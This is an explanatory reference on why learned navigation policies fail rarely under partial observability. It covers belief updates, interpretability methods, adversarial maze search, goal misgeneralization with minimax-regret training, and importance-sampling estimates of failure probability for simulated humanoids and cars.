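# Explaining rare failures of learned navigation policies under partial observability

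## Rare failures and incomplete knowledge: the basic ideas

A navigation policy is a rule that turns what a robot, vehicle or simulated character has observed so far into its next action. In a learned policy, the rule is a neural network whose weights are adjusted in training, usually through trial and error with numerical rewards (reinforcement learning) or imitation of recorded behaviour. Researchers then run the policy in episodes, each of which runs from a starting situation to success, failure or a time limit, and report the share that succeed.

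A policy can score very well on this measure and still fail badly in a few unexpected situations. Such failures are rare in the sense that they barely affect average performance under normal conditions. They are also hard to explain, because the agent does not see all of its surroundings and its designers do not fully know what the network has learned or what places it will encounter.

### States, observations and beliefs

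The standard mathematical description of an agent that cannot see everything is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, build it from these parts:

- a set of states S, each a full description of the agent's situation as far as it matters for acting;
- a set of actions A;
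- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the immediate payoff of an action;
- a set of observations, with an observation function O(o | s′), the probability of observation o once the agent has arrived in s′ (in the general form this may depend on the action too).

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's goal is to maximize expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less. Partial observability means that an observation fits more than one state and the best action depends on which of them the agent is in.

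An agent that maps its latest observation straight to an action must do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Kaelbling and colleagues note that such rules, when they are deterministic, tend to get trapped in loops. Some randomness helps, since the agent will then sometimes act differently in two places with the same appearance. Memory helps more. The ideal form of memory is a belief: a probability b(s) for every state the agent might be in, given everything it has done and observed. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

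b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before the observation is taken into account. The factor in front of it raises the probability of states that make the observation likely, relative to the others. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be divided by their total so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a robot leaves a lobby for corridor A, where a left turn at the far end leads to its charger. Its steering is poor, so it enters A only nine times in ten and otherwise enters corridor B. B has the same grey walls and length but has a staircase on the left at the end. The only visible difference is a red door halfway along A. The camera reports a door on 80% of trips down A and, by mistake, on 10% of trips down B.

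After the first move, the sum gives a belief of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Grey walls are equally likely in both corridors, so seeing them doesn't change the belief. The robot then passes the midpoint and the camera reports no door, which has probability 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B. Since 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, the belief is now two thirds for A and one third for B, and turning left is risky. If the robot goes back for a second look and again sees no door, the belief in A falls to about 31%, assuming that the camera's errors are independent. The detour brings no reward itself, but it may be the best action available because it helps the robot work out which corridor it is in.

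Kaelbling and colleagues show that a correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, no further detail of the past would help it act. Learned policies, however, do not use the formula for computing this belief. A typical one has a recurrent network, which computes a new memory at each step from the latest observation, the latest action and the old memory. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) writes this update as m_t = μ(o_t, a_t, m_{t−1}). Training shapes μ only through its effect on reward, and nothing forces the resulting memory to be a belief.

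It often comes close to one anyway. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) reports that the memory of trained agents carried a lot of information about the true belief over the task-relevant variables. That finding concerned histories produced by the agents' own policies, but the information also rose during training when the experimenters measured it on histories from partly or wholly random behaviour. This is some reassurance about unusual histories, although random behaviour differs from the unusual situations in which a policy fails.

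### What the agent does not know, and what its designers do not know

The robot in the corridor knows the building's layout but not its own position. An agent may also not know which environment it is in, for example whether the doors open inwards or the floor is slippery. Designers, by contrast, do not know which situations the policy will meet after training. They also do not know what rule the training has produced, because they specified only how the network learns, and the rule itself depends on the data.

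Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) connect these two kinds of ignorance in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, arguing that a limited set of training situations makes even a fully visible task partially observed. In one of their examples, the agent sees a whole image and guesses its label. A wrong guess reduces its reward, and it must then guess again about the same image. The best strategy on the training images is to name the right label at once, and reinforcement learning finds that strategy. But an agent that is always right the first time never practices a second guess. When it misreads a new image, it repeats the same wrong label until the episode ends, because the unchanged image produces the same output.

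Suppose that the training data leave the odds at 60 to 40 between "t-shirt" and "coat". The deterministic policy always guesses "t-shirt" and fails completely in 40% of such cases. A policy that tries "coat" second receives one small penalty in those cases and then succeeds. Ghosh (2021), in a blog post also called *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, describes the same problem in a maze that the agent sees in full from above. If a deterministic policy chooses a move into a wall, the image stays the same, so the policy chooses that move again.

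Let D be the training data and P(M | D) a probability distribution over the environments M consistent with them. Each episode begins with a random draw of M from this distribution, and the agent must act in M without being told which environment it is, even if it can observe the full state. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP and prove that a policy generalizes as well as possible, on average over P(M | D), exactly when it maximizes expected reward in it. The best policy in a POMDP generally needs memory, and a memoryless one often gains from randomness, so a task that seems to need neither may need them once the agent leaves its training set.

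Nobody can compute P(M | D) in most interesting problems. LEEP, the algorithm that Ghosh and colleagues built, approximates it by resampling the training data, and it generalized better than PPO, a standard method, on four tasks from Procgen, a suite of computer-generated video games. The distribution also depends on what one assumed before seeing any data, and the theorem doesn't cover environments that those assumptions rule out. Even the ideal policy is best only on average. More important for explaining particular failures, the theorem describes only what that ideal policy would do. A policy that runs into the same wall forever behaves as the theory predicts, but it might do so for other reasons, such as a fault in its vision, and the theory alone is not enough to identify the cause.

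### Why averages hide failures

In an example with 200 equally likely building layouts, policy F (for "fixed") always fails on layout 137 and always succeeds on the other 199. Policy R (for "random") fails at random in 0.5% of episodes on every layout. Both succeed in 99.5% of episodes overall, so measuring that rate more precisely cannot distinguish them.

Repeating runs on the same layout will distinguish the two policies. If a tester runs each layout once, Policy F produces exactly one failure, while Policy R produces one on average and has a 37% chance of producing none. If the tester then repeats a failed layout 20 times, Policy F fails all 20 times, while Policy R has about a 90% chance of completing all 20 runs without failing.

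The two policies need different explanations. The natural place to look for the cause of Policy F's failures is layout 137, which may have two corridors that look alike or a type of door absent from the training data. No feature of any layout will explain Policy R's failures, which are more likely to come from noise in the motors or in how the policy samples its actions. The policies also carry different risks. Policy F does not work for anyone who lives in layout 137, and if that layout became ten times as common, Policy F's success rate would drop to 95% while Policy R's would stay the same.

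However, a failure is random only relative to the variables that someone thought to record. Policy R's failures show no pattern by layout, but they might all occur when the robot starts with its back to a window. Sorted by starting direction, they would then look as regular as Policy F's. This is one way the designers' incomplete knowledge affects the statistics. Sorting failures also requires having some to sort, and collecting them by chance takes many runs. The simulated humanoid and car studies address this problem.

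### Three classes of cause

Once a failure repeats reliably enough to study, we can ask what happened to the information the policy needed. The cases that follow use three classes of cause. The information was unavailable if the policy never received it, unrepresented if the policy received it but did not hold it internally at the moment of choice, and misused if the policy held it but still acted wrongly. This classification was made for this reference and is not an established taxonomy.

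The staircase robot's failure could belong to any of these categories. If corridor A had no red door, no camera image would distinguish the corridors. If the camera did record the bare wall where the door should be, the network might have lost that information by the time the robot reached the turn. Or the memory might clearly indicate corridor B, but the policy turns left anyway because it learned to do so over thousands of training episodes in corridor A. Misuse also covers goal misgeneralization, in which a policy competently pursues a goal other than the intended one, as discussed with the maze-solving networks.

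Comparing a policy with the best agent that has the same observations tests whether its failures come from unavailable information. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with the game Battleship, where the player fires at a grid to sink ships it cannot see. They compare an agent that observes only whether its last shot hit, a "perfect memory" agent that also has a table of all its earlier hits and misses, and a full-state agent that sees the ships. An agent that learns to remember should be able to match the perfect-memory agent, but often no player can match the full-state agent without seeing the ships. Scoring below the perfect-memory agent therefore suggests a fault in the policy, while scoring below the full-state agent may only reflect missing information.

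Differences in performance between agents don't always come from differences in information. In simulated walking tasks with some measurements masked out, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents with partial information often beat memoryless agents with full information, so something other than missing information was limiting the memoryless agents. Network width and the number of simulations running in parallel also changed the scores. If another agent with the same sensors reliably succeeds where the policy fails, the information was obtainable, but if every agent tried so far fails, either the information is missing or the agents may all be weak. The comparison should hold the sensors fixed but not the particular history, because another agent with the same camera might go back and look for the door again. In that case, the policy lacks the observation because of an earlier choice,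 and the explanation has to start with that choice.

Researchers can probe a policy's memory to test whether it represented the available information, and intervene on the memory to test whether the policy used that information. Both methods have well-known weaknesses.

### Reading and changing a network from inside

When a network runs, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activity. The studies of failing policies repeatedly use four methods to interpret this activity.

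Attribution divides credit for an output among the inputs or among internal quantities. A common version computes how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel and displays the result as a heat map. For the robot, it might show that the left turn depended mostly on the end wall and hardly at all on the midpoint of the corridor. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, consider such methods useful for debugging and for a first look. They show which inputs matter, but not how the network processes them. Attribution maps are a reasonable way to find possible causes but poor evidence that any of them is the actual cause, because different methods can disagree substantially about the same output, and some give maps that hardly change when the network's weights change.

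A probe is a simple model, often a linear one, trained to predict a chosen quantity from the activity. One would record the robot's memory over many episodes, label each record "A" or "B", train the probe on some episodes, and test whether it predicts the label in the others. Success suggests that the information is present, but the result needs a control because a flexible enough probe can fit almost anything. Barez and colleagues describe a standard control, which is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. The difference is the first probe's selectivity. A single failed probe is only weak evidence for a verdict of "unrepresented", because the information may be present in a form that this probe cannot read.

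Probes have two further problems that matter especially for rare failures. First, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, the researcher must choose in advance which quantity to look for, which is difficult when nobody expected the failure. Second, probe accuracy is an average. A probe that identifies the corridor correctly in 99% of episodes could still be wrong in the 0.5% that end on the stairs, so researchers also need its accuracy on the failed episodes.

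The most serious limitation of probes is that a quantity can be readable without being used. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, demonstrated this in a network that counts black shapes in simple images without error. The network cuts each image into patches and passes information among them through 12 layers. They ran it on an image with two shapes and on a copy with one shape removed. They then copied the activity at the remaining shape from the two-shape run into the one-shape run, a technique called activation patching. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from one to two, although that shape was the same in both images and probes read the count poorly there. In the final layers, probes read the count from the shape patches with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the activity had no effect on the answer. A researcher using only probes would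 therefore have looked for the count in the wrong place. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

Later work is consistent with this. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that both a probe and the model used changed the model's output substantially more than removing the same number of features that only the probe used. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) attributes part of the problem to how people fit probes. Ordinary least-squares probes decoded their target but pointed in directions that the network did not use. Probes with a penalty on large weights did much better, provided that the researchers chose the penalty by testing which value gave the most faithful interventions. The problem therefore seems partly fixable, but the fix itself depends on interventions.

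An intervention changes an internal quantity while the network runs to test whether the behaviour changes too. Two kinds are patching and removal. If a probe reads the corridor from the activity h along a direction w, replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w removes the component along w and leaves the rest unchanged. If behaviour then gets worse, the network was probably using that information. If a patch from a run in which the robot correctly turned right makes the failing robot turn right, the patched activity was enough to produce the better choice in that setting. Barez and colleagues call these two properties necessity and sufficiency, and they add a third, specificity, which means that the change should leave unrelated behaviour unaffected.

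Interventions give the best evidence of the four methods, but they can still mislead. Removing information that the network uses may have no effect if the network holds a second copy, and a removal that has a large effect may have damaged something else. Barez and colleagues also report that the set of components researchers identify as producing a behaviour typically explains 60 to 80% of its variation, and that components outside the set may handle edge cases. The unexplained remainder is tolerable for ordinary behaviour, but it could contain the whole explanation of a rare failure. An intervention that explains how a policy normally turns corners may therefore explain little about the one corner where it goes wrong.

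Sparse autoencoders address the problem of having to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes the activity h, rewrites it as a long list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds h from that list as a sum of learned directions. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt activity. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, and it pushes most of them to zero; λ sets how hard. Some versions drop the second term and simply keep the k strongest features. The hope is that each feature will track one recognizable thing, such as a door on the left, which a researcher can then identify by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

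Good reconstruction does not guarantee this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests of four types of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. Barez and colleagues report that, on real networks, two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features. A general feature may also fail to activate on some inputs it should cover, because a narrower feature activates instead.

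The instability is a particular problem for studying rare failures, because rare features vary a good deal between training runs, while frequent, clear ones tend to reappear. The training objective gives some reason to expect this, because a pattern of activity that occurs only on layout 137 makes up about 0.5% of the examples, and an autoencoder can leave it out with little increase in reconstruction error. A feature that seems to mark the cause of a rare failure therefore needs the same removal and patching tests as a direction found with a probe, and it should reappear when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start.

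## Maze agents that fail on simple mazes

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (2018), Ruderman, Everett and colleagues at DeepMind looked for cases like layout 137 in real policies. They studied reinforcement learning agents whose task was to find a goal in computer-generated 3D mazes. The agents saw the mazes in first person, so walls hid most of the layout. Agents of this kind matched human players on average, but the team found mazes where they failed to reach the goal, and some of these were surprisingly simple.

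An earlier study, *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016), compared agents' rewards with those of a professional game player in such mazes. The small mazes measured 5 × 10 and the large ones 9 × 15, and an episode lasted 3,600 or 10,800 time steps, long enough to reach the goal several times. The agents matched the human score in two mazes where the goal never moved. When the goal moved between episodes, they reached about 91% of the human score in one maze and 59% in the other. Because rare failures don't show up in such totals, the DeepMind team looked at the failure probability on each maze separately.

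### Searching for the mazes where an agent fails

Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, an article on DeepMind's testing research, describe the method as derivative-free optimization that minimizes the agent's expected reward. "Derivative-free" means that the search uses only the scores the agent obtains. It does not need to calculate how a small change in the maze would change the score, which would be awkward because a wall is either there or not. A search of this kind runs in a loop:

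1. Propose a set of maze layouts.
2. Run the agent several times on each and estimate how often it succeeds.
3. Keep the layouts with the lowest success and alter them slightly, for instance by moving walls.
4. Run the agent on the altered layouts and repeat.

Kohli and colleagues report that random sampling almost never found a maze with a high failure probability, but the search did. Their chart shows failure probabilities near zero for most mazes and near one for a small fraction. This pattern is closer to Policy F, which always fails on one layout, than to Policy R.

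If an agent always fails on one maze in 10,000, a tester who draws 1,000 mazes at random has less than a 10% chance of drawing a bad one. The search repeatedly keeps and alters the worst layouts, so it does better only if bad mazes have neighbours that are somewhat bad. For example, a maze with a 30% failure rate might be a few wall changes away from one with a 90% rate. The search's success therefore suggests that the failures depend on a property of the layout that varies by degree, but it doesn't identify that property.

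Because the search selects the mazes with the worst scores, it also picks up mazes where the agent was merely unlucky. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of episodes on every maze, purely by chance. Among 10,000 mazes with three runs each, about one should show three failures out of three, since 0.05³ × 10,000 = 1.25. New runs on that maze would show that the agent usually succeeds there. The DeepMind failures do not seem to be due to chance, because they persisted through a further step that requires many new runs.

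### Removing walls while the failure remains

That step was to simplify the mazes. A natural way to do this is to remove a wall, run the agent again, and leave the wall out if the agent still fails. Kohli and colleagues report that the probability of failure remained high even after many walls were removed. Their illustration shows an agent's normal path through a complicated maze next to a failed path in a very simple one.

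Simplifying a maze helps explain the agent's failure by ruling out possible causes. Suppose the original maze has six dead ends that look alike, and the agent might fail because it confuses them. If it still fails when only one dead end remains, that confusion is not necessary for the failure. If simplification continues until removing any remaining wall would let the agent succeed, it also gives a counterfactual explanation, that the agent would have found the goal if a particular wall had been absent. This does not establish whether the wall hides the goal, resembles something from training, or turns the agent into a loop.

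The cause of the failure may also change as the maze is simplified. A maze with few walls has large open spaces, which the training program may rarely have produced. An agent might fail on the original maze because it confuses two corridors, and on the simplified one because it has hardly ever crossed an open room. A single cause is more plausible if the agent's paths show it circling the same corner at every stage.

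### What could explain the failures

The agent's limited view is a weak explanation by itself, because the view is equally limited in the mazes the agent solves. A simple maze also doesn't usually require information that a first-person view cannot supply. In a maze without loops, an agent that keeps following one wall will eventually pass through every corridor, with no map and almost no memory, so a policy with the same camera could find the goal given enough time. If the failing agent never sees the goal, that is a result of where it chose to go. Of the three classes of cause, unavailable information is therefore unlikely to be the root of the problem. The other two are unrepresented and misused information, and the search cannot distinguish between them.

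Ruderman and colleagues found that mazes on which one agent failed also caused other agents to fail, including some with significantly different architectures. This is the best clue to the cause, because a quirk in one network's weights cannot explain it. The agents presumably trained on similar mazes with similar rewards, and Ruderman and colleagues ask whether biases in the distribution of mazes could be responsible. For example, if the generator seldom placed a goal behind a certain arrangement of walls, every agent would have had little reason to learn to look there.

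However, mazes can also be hard in themselves, in which case agents would fail on the same ones whatever their training. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tests networks that are given the whole maze and must mark a shortest path. Six trained networks, each tested on 1,000 mazes, produced 36 failures on 20 different mazes, whereas randomly scattered failures would have fallen on about 35. Four of the six networks got the same maze wrong. Failures can thus recur across training runs even without partial observability. The mazes' own difficulty may well play a part here, because 22 of the 33 wrong answers were complete paths just two steps longer than necessary, and having many routes of nearly equal length makes that error more likely. Inherent difficulty is a less attractive explanation for failures on the DeepMind mazes because those mazes were simple, although "simple" there means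 simple to a human eye. A direct test would be to train the same agents on mazes from a different generator and check whether the failures shift to different mazes.

Other work has tried to find the cause of a failure by testing each kind of decision separately. *AMaze* (2024), a maze generator for testing agents, places signs in its mazes, some helpful and some misleading. Success over a whole maze is a poor guide to what went wrong, because an agent that takes one wrong turn has little information on how to get back and may then fail everything that follows. The correct decision at each point is known, so the evaluation also presents the agent with each type of input on its own: an empty corridor, a corridor with a lure, an intersection with a clue, and an intersection with a trap. This can show that an agent reads clues correctly but falls for traps, which can't be seen from the success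 rate alone.

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) varies one mechanism of a maze at a time while keeping the graphics, available actions and scoring fixed. Three vision-language models solved 6 of 150 episodes. Two newer models solved 18 of 100, and their success depended far less on the length of the solution, but neither solved any maze that contained a switch. The paper attributes this to difficulty discovering what objects do. These failures are common, but the design would also suit rare ones. It gives stronger evidence of when the models fail than of why. The paper proposes rebuilding the same mazes in text to find out whether the models fail to perceive the scene or fail to plan.

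### Agents that explore without using what they have seen

*A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) suggests one mechanism for these failures. It tested whether maze agents remember the way to a goal they have already found. The agent was a simplified version of the recurrent network from *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, and it received the current image, its last action and its last reward. It had 1,200 steps to reach the goal as often as possible. Each time it reached the goal, it earned 10 points and returned to a starting point in the same maze, with the goal in the same place.

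An agent with a good habit of exploring can score well on this task without remembering anything. To separate the two abilities, Dhiman and colleagues compared the time to the first discovery with the average time for later visits. If the agent reaches the goal N times, first at step τ₁ and last at step τ_N, the ratio is

(N − 1) τ₁ / (τ_N − τ₁)

Suppose an agent first finds the goal at step 300 and reaches it four more times by step 900. The later visits take 150 steps each on average, so the ratio of the first search time to the average later time is 2, and the agent has probably learned something from its first trip. A ratio near 1 means that the agent takes as long to find the goal again as it did the first time. A second measure divided the distance travelled on the later trips by the approximate shortest distance.

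The researchers then made the task harder in five stages by randomizing the start, the goal and finally the maze. In a fixed maze with a fixed goal, the agents took nearly the shortest path. When the maze stayed fixed but the goal moved between episodes, the ratio was above 1 on average, so the agents used what they had seen, but their routes were longer than necessary. When agents trained on 1,000 mazes were tested on 100 new ones, the researchers found no measurable use of earlier experience. Average reward rose as the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, then stayed flat up to 1,000. The researchers suggest that the agents had learned an average exploration strategy, for which 100 mazes provided enough variety.

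Dhiman and colleagues describe this as a failure to transfer the skill to unseen maps. But in their tests, the agents trained on 1,000 mazes also had a ratio close to 1 on ten of those training mazes. These agents seem never to have learned to reuse a route, perhaps because exploring well earned enough reward.

In a very simple maze, a square loop with two routes to the goal, the agent set off in whichever direction it happened to face and took the shorter route 50.4% of the time (± 12.8%), no better than chance. In a second very simple maze, where the choice did not depend on the starting direction, it took the shorter route 42.6% of the time, but the spread of ± 35.1% is too wide to conclude much. Changing the wall textures or removing the small rewards scattered around the maze made no significant difference, so unfamiliar scenery was probably not the cause.

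The researchers also made attribution maps, using the gradient of the training loss with respect to each pixel. For most of an episode, the maps highlighted a thin band in the middle of the image. This band appeared both for an agent trained and tested on a single maze and for one trained on 1,000 mazes, so it cannot explain why only one kind of agent reuses its routes.

In this case too, missing information in the camera images does not explain the failure, at least after the first visit, because the agent had just travelled a route to the goal. Either its memory no longer held the route or the policy did not use it, and probing the memory would have helped to tell which. The behaviour also suggests a hypothesis about the DeepMind mazes. An agent with a fixed exploration habit can find the goal in nearly every maze but follow the same circuit forever in a few. Agents with different architectures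 might acquire the same habit from the same kind of training mazes, which would explain the transfer. This remains a guess, since the agents and mazes were not the same, but a simple first test would be to turn the agent around at the start of a failing maze.

### Training on hard layouts

Ruderman and colleagues hoped that finding failures automatically would help people to develop more robust agents. One way to do so is to train on the layouts where the agent does worst, but "worst" needs a careful definition. A search for the lowest reward works as a test if every maze has a solution. As a rule for choosing training mazes, it would favour mazes whose goal is walled off, from which an agent can learn nothing. Later methods therefore tend to use regret, the gap between what the policy achieves and what the best policy could achieve on the same layout. For a policy π and a layout θ, with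 V for expected total reward,

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

An impossible maze has zero regret because no policy can do better. A minimax regret policy makes its largest regret over all layouts as small as possible.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, applied this objective to goal misgeneralization. In their main example, a mouse must find cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze, so "go to the corner" works almost as well in training as "go to the cheese". Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 0.1% of training mazes, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the average reward is within a tolerance of 0.01 of the best possible. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training may end with this policy. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after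 training, the same policy fails most of the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere is no larger than the tolerance. Their theorem shows only that this failure is possible, because it does not model which policy training tends to find among those within the tolerance.

Minimax regret rules out the outcome if the policy observes the whole layout, because some policy then has zero regret on every layout. A policy within 0.01 of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.01 on any mixture of layouts, including one where the cheese is never in the corner.

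Partial observability weakens this guarantee. Suppose two mazes look identical from the start, but the goal is ten steps to the left in one and ten steps to the right in the other, and a wrong turn adds 20 steps. If the reward shrinks by 1% per step, the correct turn is worth about 0.90 and the wrong one 0.74. No policy can always turn correctly in both mazes. The best it can do is choose at random, which gives a regret of about 0.08 in each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a modified bound still holds after allowing for this unavoidable regret, but a guarantee of "within 0.09 of the best" is much less useful than one of "within 0.01".

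Their experiments used three tasks on 15 × 15 grids, with the whole grid visible and no recurrent memory. The first was the corner task. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and in the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training mazes for the key task usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a policy that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time collecting more keys than there were chests to open. The researchers varied the share of revealing layouts in training from 0.001% to 10% and tested the policies on 256 revealing layouts.

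They compared three ways of choosing training layouts:

- Domain randomization draws them at random from the fixed training distribution.
- Robust prioritized level replay, or PLR⊥, also draws them at random but stores the ones with the highest estimated regret and trains on those.
- ACCEL also makes random edits to stored layouts and keeps the edited versions with high regret, much like the DeepMind search turned into a training method.

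Domain randomization produced policies with the wrong goal until revealing layouts made up about 10% of training in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly with 1% revealing layouts. When given the true best score for each layout, ACCEL generalized correctly in every task at every nonzero share tested. To show where a policy went wrong, the researchers also moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, keeping the walls and starting point fixed. Policies succeeded at more of these positions when they were trained with better methods or a larger share of revealing layouts.

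The true best score is rarely known, however, so in practice the methods use the highest score that any training run has achieved on the layout. In the key task, where an agent is unlikely to score well on a revealing layout by chance, this estimate was so poor that ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. In mazes like DeepMind's, if an agent has failed on a maze every time, its best and current scores would both be zero. The estimated regret would then also be zero, and the method would treat the maze as if it had no solution. A path-finding program could supply the missing best score, but it would overstate what an agent with a first-person view could achieve.

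The methods must also be able to generate the rare layouts. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary layout into a revealing one, so when the share of revealing layouts was zero, it had none to train on. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented the failure even at a share of zero. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must follow varied instructions. Randomly pairing instructions with layouts often gives impossible combinations, so its method selects solvable pairs at the edge of the agent's ability. This method outperformed domain randomization.

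The mouse experiments identify a cause at the level of training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed the share of revealing layouts while keeping the training method fixed, and saw the failure appear or disappear. A similar experiment with the DeepMind mazes would add the kind of maze that agents fail on to training in known proportions. Researchers would first need to describe what those mazes have in common, and a list of examples does not provide that description.

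## Estimating how often a simulated humanoid falls or a simulated car crashes

A search over maze layouts can find mazes on which an agent fails, but it does not measure how often the agent will encounter them. To decide whether a policy is reliable enough to use, people usually need its failure probability, the chance that an episode drawn from the stated test conditions ends in failure. Measuring this probability takes many episodes when failures are rare, and the methods that need fewer episodes depend on how well failures can be predicted.

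### The cost of random testing

Suppose a tester runs N independent random episodes and sees no failures. If the failure probability is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. That equals 5% when pN is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/N. A thousand episodes without a failure therefore rule out a failure probability above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not one of 0.1%.

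Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so the company should use a car only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles. By the 3/N bound, the company would have to test the car for 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident of this.

Measuring a failure probability takes even more episodes than bounding it. If failures occur with probability p, an estimate from N random episodes has a typical relative error of about 1/√(pN), so reducing the error to 10% requires about 100 failures. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 episodes, this takes about 10 million episodes. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating rare events, gives the same figure.

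Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After roughly 300,000 episodes of training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than were used in training.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The method of Uesato and colleagues separates what the tester controls from what the tester does not. The starting condition X is under the tester's control. All other randomness, such as noise in the simulator or in the policy's choice of actions, goes into Z, which the tester neither sees nor controls. The function c(X, Z) is 1 if the episode ends in failure and 0 otherwise. If the test conditions draw starts from a density p_X, the failure probability is the average

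p = E[c(X, Z)]

In the earlier example of 200 building layouts, Policy F's failures depend only on X, and Policy R's only on Z.

In the humanoid task, X is a standing pose, and the policy fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres. The researchers took the poses from episodes in which another trained agent had stayed upright, so impossible starting poses are unlikely to explain the falls. In the driving task, X is the shape of a race track, and the policy fails if the car hits a wall. The car receives 15 numbers describing its position, its velocity and the nearby track, but not the shape of the whole track, so partial observability could contribute to its crashes.

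Let f*(x) be the probability of failure from start x, averaged over Z. A tester who knew f* could find a failure fastest by repeatedly testing the start where f* is highest. The final agent fails too rarely to learn f* from its episodes alone, so Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor f on episodes from the agent's training, when earlier versions failed more often. The record of each episode contained the start, the outcome, how far training had progressed and how much noise the training method was adding to the actions. They left out the earliest episodes, when the agent failed very often, and used the last 200,000 for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for the car. Training had already produced these records, so the predictor needed no extra simulation.

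To search for failures, they drew 10,000 random starts for the humanoid, or 1,000 for the car, and ran the agent only from the start with the highest predicted risk. They repeated this until the agent failed. Across five humanoid agents, the median number of episodes to a first failure was 33, compared with 110,000 for random testing. Across five driving agents, it was 5, compared with 1,000. In the median humanoid case, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

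### Correcting for the choice of hard starts

A tester who favours hard starts will see too many failures. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws n starts from a different density q, and gives each failure a weight that makes up for how much more or less often q produces that start:

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [p_X(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] c(xᵢ, zᵢ)

If q produces a start ten times too often, each failure from it counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased (right on average over repeated evaluations) as long as q can produce every start from which the agent can fail.

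The choice of q affects how much the estimate varies. Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance is smallest when

q(x) ∝ p_X(x) √f*(x)

The square root keeps low-risk starts from being sampled too rarely. If the tester sampled in proportion to f* itself, an occasional failure from one of these starts would receive a very large weight. In practice, the tester uses f in place of f*, drawing a start from p_X and keeping it with probability √f(x). This produces the right density without running the agent on the rejected starts.

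Suppose that 99.9% of starts are easy and fail with probability 0.00001, while 0.1% are hard and fail with probability 0.1. The failure probability is

0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00011

or about one in 9,100. The square roots of the two risks are about 0.0032 and 0.32. Multiplying each by its share of starts gives 0.00316 for the easy starts and 0.00032 for the hard ones, so hard starts now make up about 9% of tests instead of 0.1%. A failure from a hard start counts as 0.011 of a failure, and one from an easy start counts as 1.1. In 10,000 tests, the tester can expect about 91 failures from hard starts, which count as 1.0 in total, and 0.09 from easy starts, which count as 0.1. Dividing 1.1 by 10,000 gives the correct answer of 0.00011. An estimate with a typical error of 10% takes about 100,000 tests, against 910,000 for random testing.

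Testing only hard starts would produce a failure after about ten episodes, but would not measure the risk from easy ones. Finding a failure therefore takes far fewer episodes than estimating its probability, as the experiments also show. To get within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95% of the time, the method needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid, while random testing needed 510,000, or 34 times as many. For the car, the method needed 750 and random testing needed 11,000, about 14 times as many. These savings are large, but well below the savings in failure search.

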